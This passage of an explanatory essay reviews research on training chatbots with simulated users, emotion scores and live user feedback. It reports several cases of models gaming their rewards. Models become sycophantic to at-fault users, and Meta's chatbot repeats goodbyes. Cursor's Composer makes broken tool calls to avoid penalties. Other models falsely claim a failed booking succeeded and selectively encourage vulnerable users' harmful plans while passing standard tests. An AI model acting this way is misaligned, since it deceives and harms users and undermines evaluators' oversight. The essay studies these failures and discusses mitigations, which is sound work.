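The main evidence for the score comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulator. It reports a correlation of 0.82 between the simulator's emotion scores and ratings on an established questionnaire about counselling relationships. But a language model, DeepSeek-V3, filled in the questionnaire from the thoughts the simulator had written for its character, and by default DeepSeek-V3 also played the character. The correlation therefore shows that the simulated thoughts and scores are consistent with each other,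 which in Campbell and Fiske's terms is much closer to reliability than to validity.

Current simulators give little reason to be confident that real people would react in the same way. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that imitating particular users remains difficult and that GPT-5 did not do much better than a base model with 8 billion parameters.

### Simulated users who want agreement

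The simulated users' hidden wishes in RLVER affect what the model learns. Of the 500 users, 66 want the assistant to agree that they are not at fault, and another 57 want sincere praise for what they did. These two groups make up 24.6 per cent of the users.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50 per cent and trained the same small model on each mixture. They gave the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The original model told 34 per cent of these at-fault writers that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, but each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

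Asking for honesty hardly helped. In runs with at least as large a share of validation-seekers as RLVER, the rate rose by about 13 points for at-fault writers who asked for nothing in particular and by 11 for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong. The models could still distinguish people at fault from people who weren't as well as before, but they had become more likely to take the writer's side in both cases.

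The likely reason is that the model couldn't see which users wanted agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing earns 4 extra points from a validation-seeker and loses 1 point with anyone else. If s is the share of validation-seekers, agreeing with everyone changes the average reward by

4s − (1 − s) = 5s − 1

This is positive whenever s is above 20 per cent, so a minority can make agreement the better-rewarded response across the whole population. When the researchers gave the model each user's goal during training, it instead sided with declared validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault users less often than the original model did.

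The controlled experiments used one main model and one family of simulator, so the size of the effect may differ with other models and simulators. Five of six usable models that other teams had released after similar empathy training also sided more often than their originals with at-fault writers who asked for honesty. Those models differed from their originals in other ways too. As with flattery, a more accurate emotion score wouldn't solve this problem.

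### Predicted reactions and described emotions

*EmoLLM* and *FACES* handle emotion differently from RLVER. In *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a reply and then predicts, from the user's perspective, how the user's needs, view of the situation and emotions will change. A judging model scores how plausible this prediction is and how well it fits the conversation. Another part of the reward depends on the predicted course of the user's emotions over the whole conversation. Separate scores cover qualities such as factual reliability.

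In simulated emotional-support conversations, the score for appropriate empathy rose from 3.84 to 4.92, compared with 4.10 for RLVER. But the model's prediction of how its reply will affect the user may be plausible and still false. For example, a judge may accept the prediction that a gentle reply will comfort someone whose mother has just died, even though the person wanted help with the funeral. Because the same model writes the reply and predicts its effect, training might also favour bland replies whose effects are easy to predict.

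Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, worked on emotional support with images as well as text, and they checked their reward against people. Their model describes what it sees, the user's emotion and the situation, chooses a strategy and then replies. Each part gets a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is

R = (visual + emotion + situation) / 3 × strategy × outcome

Three annotators rated 150 candidate replies, and the reward correlated with their ratings of overall quality at 0.72. In a later test, the annotators preferred the trained model's replies to those of an earlier system in 75 per cent of 450 comparisons, with all replies cut to 15 words. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come mostly from errors in the judging model's assessments. RLVER had no comparable human check.

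Still, the annotators judged the replies, not what anyone felt. The emotion part of the reward measured how closely the model's description of the emotion matched the dataset's. *FACES* is therefore better supported than RLVER as a method for producing replies that observers find supportive, but neither has shown that the person receiving them feels better.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has used its users' reactions to train AI. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold down on a reply to give it a heart, and about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

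Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, the reward model scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which had not been trained to get hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests.

The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

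| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise is small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The percentages for helpfulness are harder to interpret because they come from a reward model trained on comparisons, so only the gap between two scores is meaningful. The gap between the baseline and the aggressive version was 0.25. If it were the same for every prompt, the formula for human preferences would predict that annotators choose the baseline's reply about 56 per cent of the time. That is a noticeable loss, but smaller than the 16 per cent figure may suggest.

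The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had written only "ok" or gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. A goodbye had been a sign that a conversation had gone well, but training led the model to produce it regardless. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

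However, the goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. They appeared in about 2 per cent more replies, and even if each was still twice as likely as average to get a heart, this would add only about 2 per cent to the total number of hearts. Most of the rise probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues describe. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

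The reward model still predicted heart presses accurately after it had been used as a training target. Its average score rose by about 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, both within the margin of error of the live results, so inaccurate prediction can't have been the main problem. Users did press the heart more often, but we can't tell from the trial how much of the increase came from happier users and how much from replies that merely invite a heart. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a proxy and that their training doesn't directly optimise users' true satisfaction. They also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

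### Cursor's coding model

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, the AI model in its code editor. The company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. In live tests, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and a measure of whether the model's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent. Responses also became about 10 per cent faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of the code.

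Whether a programmer keeps an assistant's edits is useful extra evidence, since they may thank it politely and delete its work a minute later. Composer still learned two ways to avoid penalties. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests it makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Those failures and the user's reactions to them never reached the training process, so no reward model misread the user. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

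Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of replies with edits would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. In the meantime, dissatisfied messages might well have become rarer, because users would have had fewer edits to be annoyed by.

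### The rhythm of a conversation

A developer can also infer satisfaction from how a conversation unfolds, without judging the content of the messages. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured features such as how much the assistant repeated itself, how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal and how long the pauses were.

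The study used a better criterion than usual, because the participants had rated their own satisfaction. The task was to identify which of two conversations by the same person had the higher rating, so guessing would be right half the time. The movement features alone were right 68.20 per cent of the time, a language model that read the transcripts 70.04 per cent, and the two combined 80.17 per cent. The large improvement from combining them suggests that each captures information the other misses.

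This is good evidence that the features describe satisfaction, but this work didn't use them as a training target. One of the strongest warning signs of dissatisfaction was an assistant that repeated itself. A model trained to avoid repetition could learn to solve the problem, or it could learn to word each failed answer differently. For the study, participants had also written down their goals, which users of an ordinary product don't do.

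A reward could also be based on voices or faces, but both can be poor guides to felt emotion, as with the judo winners' smiles and the unacted speech. A reward based on smiles would probably favour jokes, and one based on lively voices might favour provocation. *FACES* avoids this danger because it rewards the model for describing an image correctly, not for making the person in it smile.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

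The most worrying results concern users whom a model can lead into giving good feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model behaved safely at first in almost all their tests, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

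In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the model learned to encourage the users who rewarded it for doing so.

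The researchers then made only some of the therapist's clients susceptible, by adding background notes implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these clients made up 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of a hundred conversations would contain, on average, about two harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either.

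These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble. The 2 per cent result requires only that a small minority of real people reward bad advice, which is plausible, and that the model can recognise them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* suggests why recognition matters. The model gave validation to the users who sought it when it could detect what they wanted, but became more agreeable to everyone when it couldn't. A memory that stores notes about a user's personality could therefore push a model from a general bias, which evaluators can find fairly easily, towards one that affects only the most vulnerable users.

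### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer trying to get work done will complain when it cheats, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. Their argument is conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want".

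That premise assumes most of what needs proving. If the reward did capture what users want, a higher reward would mean a better model and there would be nothing to catch. A weaker argument, that real users have information a simulator lacks, is more convincing. But this information exposes a hack only if the user notices the failure, minds it at the time and reacts in a way that reaches the company. Programmers are unusually well placed to do this because they can run the code. The traveller whose ticket doesn't exist can't see the failure until later, and the person whose therapist encourages a theft may be pleased with the advice.

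Even at Cursor, user reactions alone weren't enough to catch both problems. The broken tool calls removed the relevant examples from the data, and the company caught the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code.

### Combining and limiting rewards

Most developers combine several rewards so that a gain in one can't easily hide a loss in another. How they combine them matters. Suppose a model scores replies for understanding, choice of strategy and final result. One reply scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another scores 0.6 on all three.

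| Method | Lopsided reply | Even reply | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | Lopsided |
| Harmonic mean | 0.42 | 0.60 | Even |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.22 | Even |

*PERM* (2026) uses a harmonic mean of three empathy scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply, and *FACES* multiplies its scores. When Shi and colleagues applied PERM's method to a small model, the model's score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its coding and medical answers improved modestly, so training for empathy doesn't have to damage other abilities. The training didn't correct the model's sycophancy, however. Multiplying scores helps only if at least one of them falls when the reply is bad, and if all three judges reward a warm tone, they will all give a warm but false answer a high score.

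Meta's team suggested giving a reply credit for hearts only if it was already helpful enough. They expected this to allow a goodbye when the user was leaving and to stop the repeated ones, but left it for future work. Instead, they limited the weight on hearts. The version with a moderate weight showed none of the repetitive goodbyes and lost little helpfulness, but "bye" still became almost three times as common. A low weight limits the damage without changing what the signal rewards, and a safe weight may stop being safe when another part of the training changes, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

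Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training of Williams and colleagues' models reduced the harm only slightly but improved the models' results on safety tests, which could make a developer overconfident. Using a language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left subtler forms of manipulation.

### Waiting for the outcome

A developer can also delay the feedback until the user has seen what a reply led to, which is called hindsight feedback. The traveller who was pleased with the booking would give a different rating at the airport. Jackson and colleagues expect a similar change as coding agents take on longer tasks, because users will react less often but will be judging finished work.

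Delayed ratings are scarcer, and it is harder to tell which reply led to them. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, are much harder to predict from a reply. The delay also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Although these users gave their ratings after trying the harmful activity, the ratings still came too early to reflect harms that, in the case of smoking, can take decades to appear.

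### Asking people outside training

Developers can most directly address the gap between users' apparent and actual states by asking a random sample of users how they feel or whether they got what they wanted, and never training on the answers. If a new version of the model raises the reward by 10 points and self-reported satisfaction by 9, most of the gain is probably real. If self-reported satisfaction rises by only 1 point, the model has probably learned to make users appear satisfied.

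Such a survey doesn't have to be enormous. To have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two versions, a developer needs roughly

16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

people for each version. If ratings out of 100 have a standard deviation of 25 and the developer wants to detect a difference of 3 points, that comes to about 1,100. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, so the developer should also compare how often each group presses the buttons that supply the reward.

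A company that keeps survey answers out of the reward model still selects for good survey results, though more slowly, if it tests twenty versions and always releases the one with the best result. It can reduce this problem by changing the questions occasionally and keeping one survey out of release decisions.

Users can't report a failure they don't know about, such as the missed order in the customer-service simulations, so developers also need to check outcomes directly. But asking users is the obvious way to answer a question like the one Meta's trial left open. Each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts, and a short survey of about 1,100 users per version could have tested whether the people who gave more hearts were also more satisfied.
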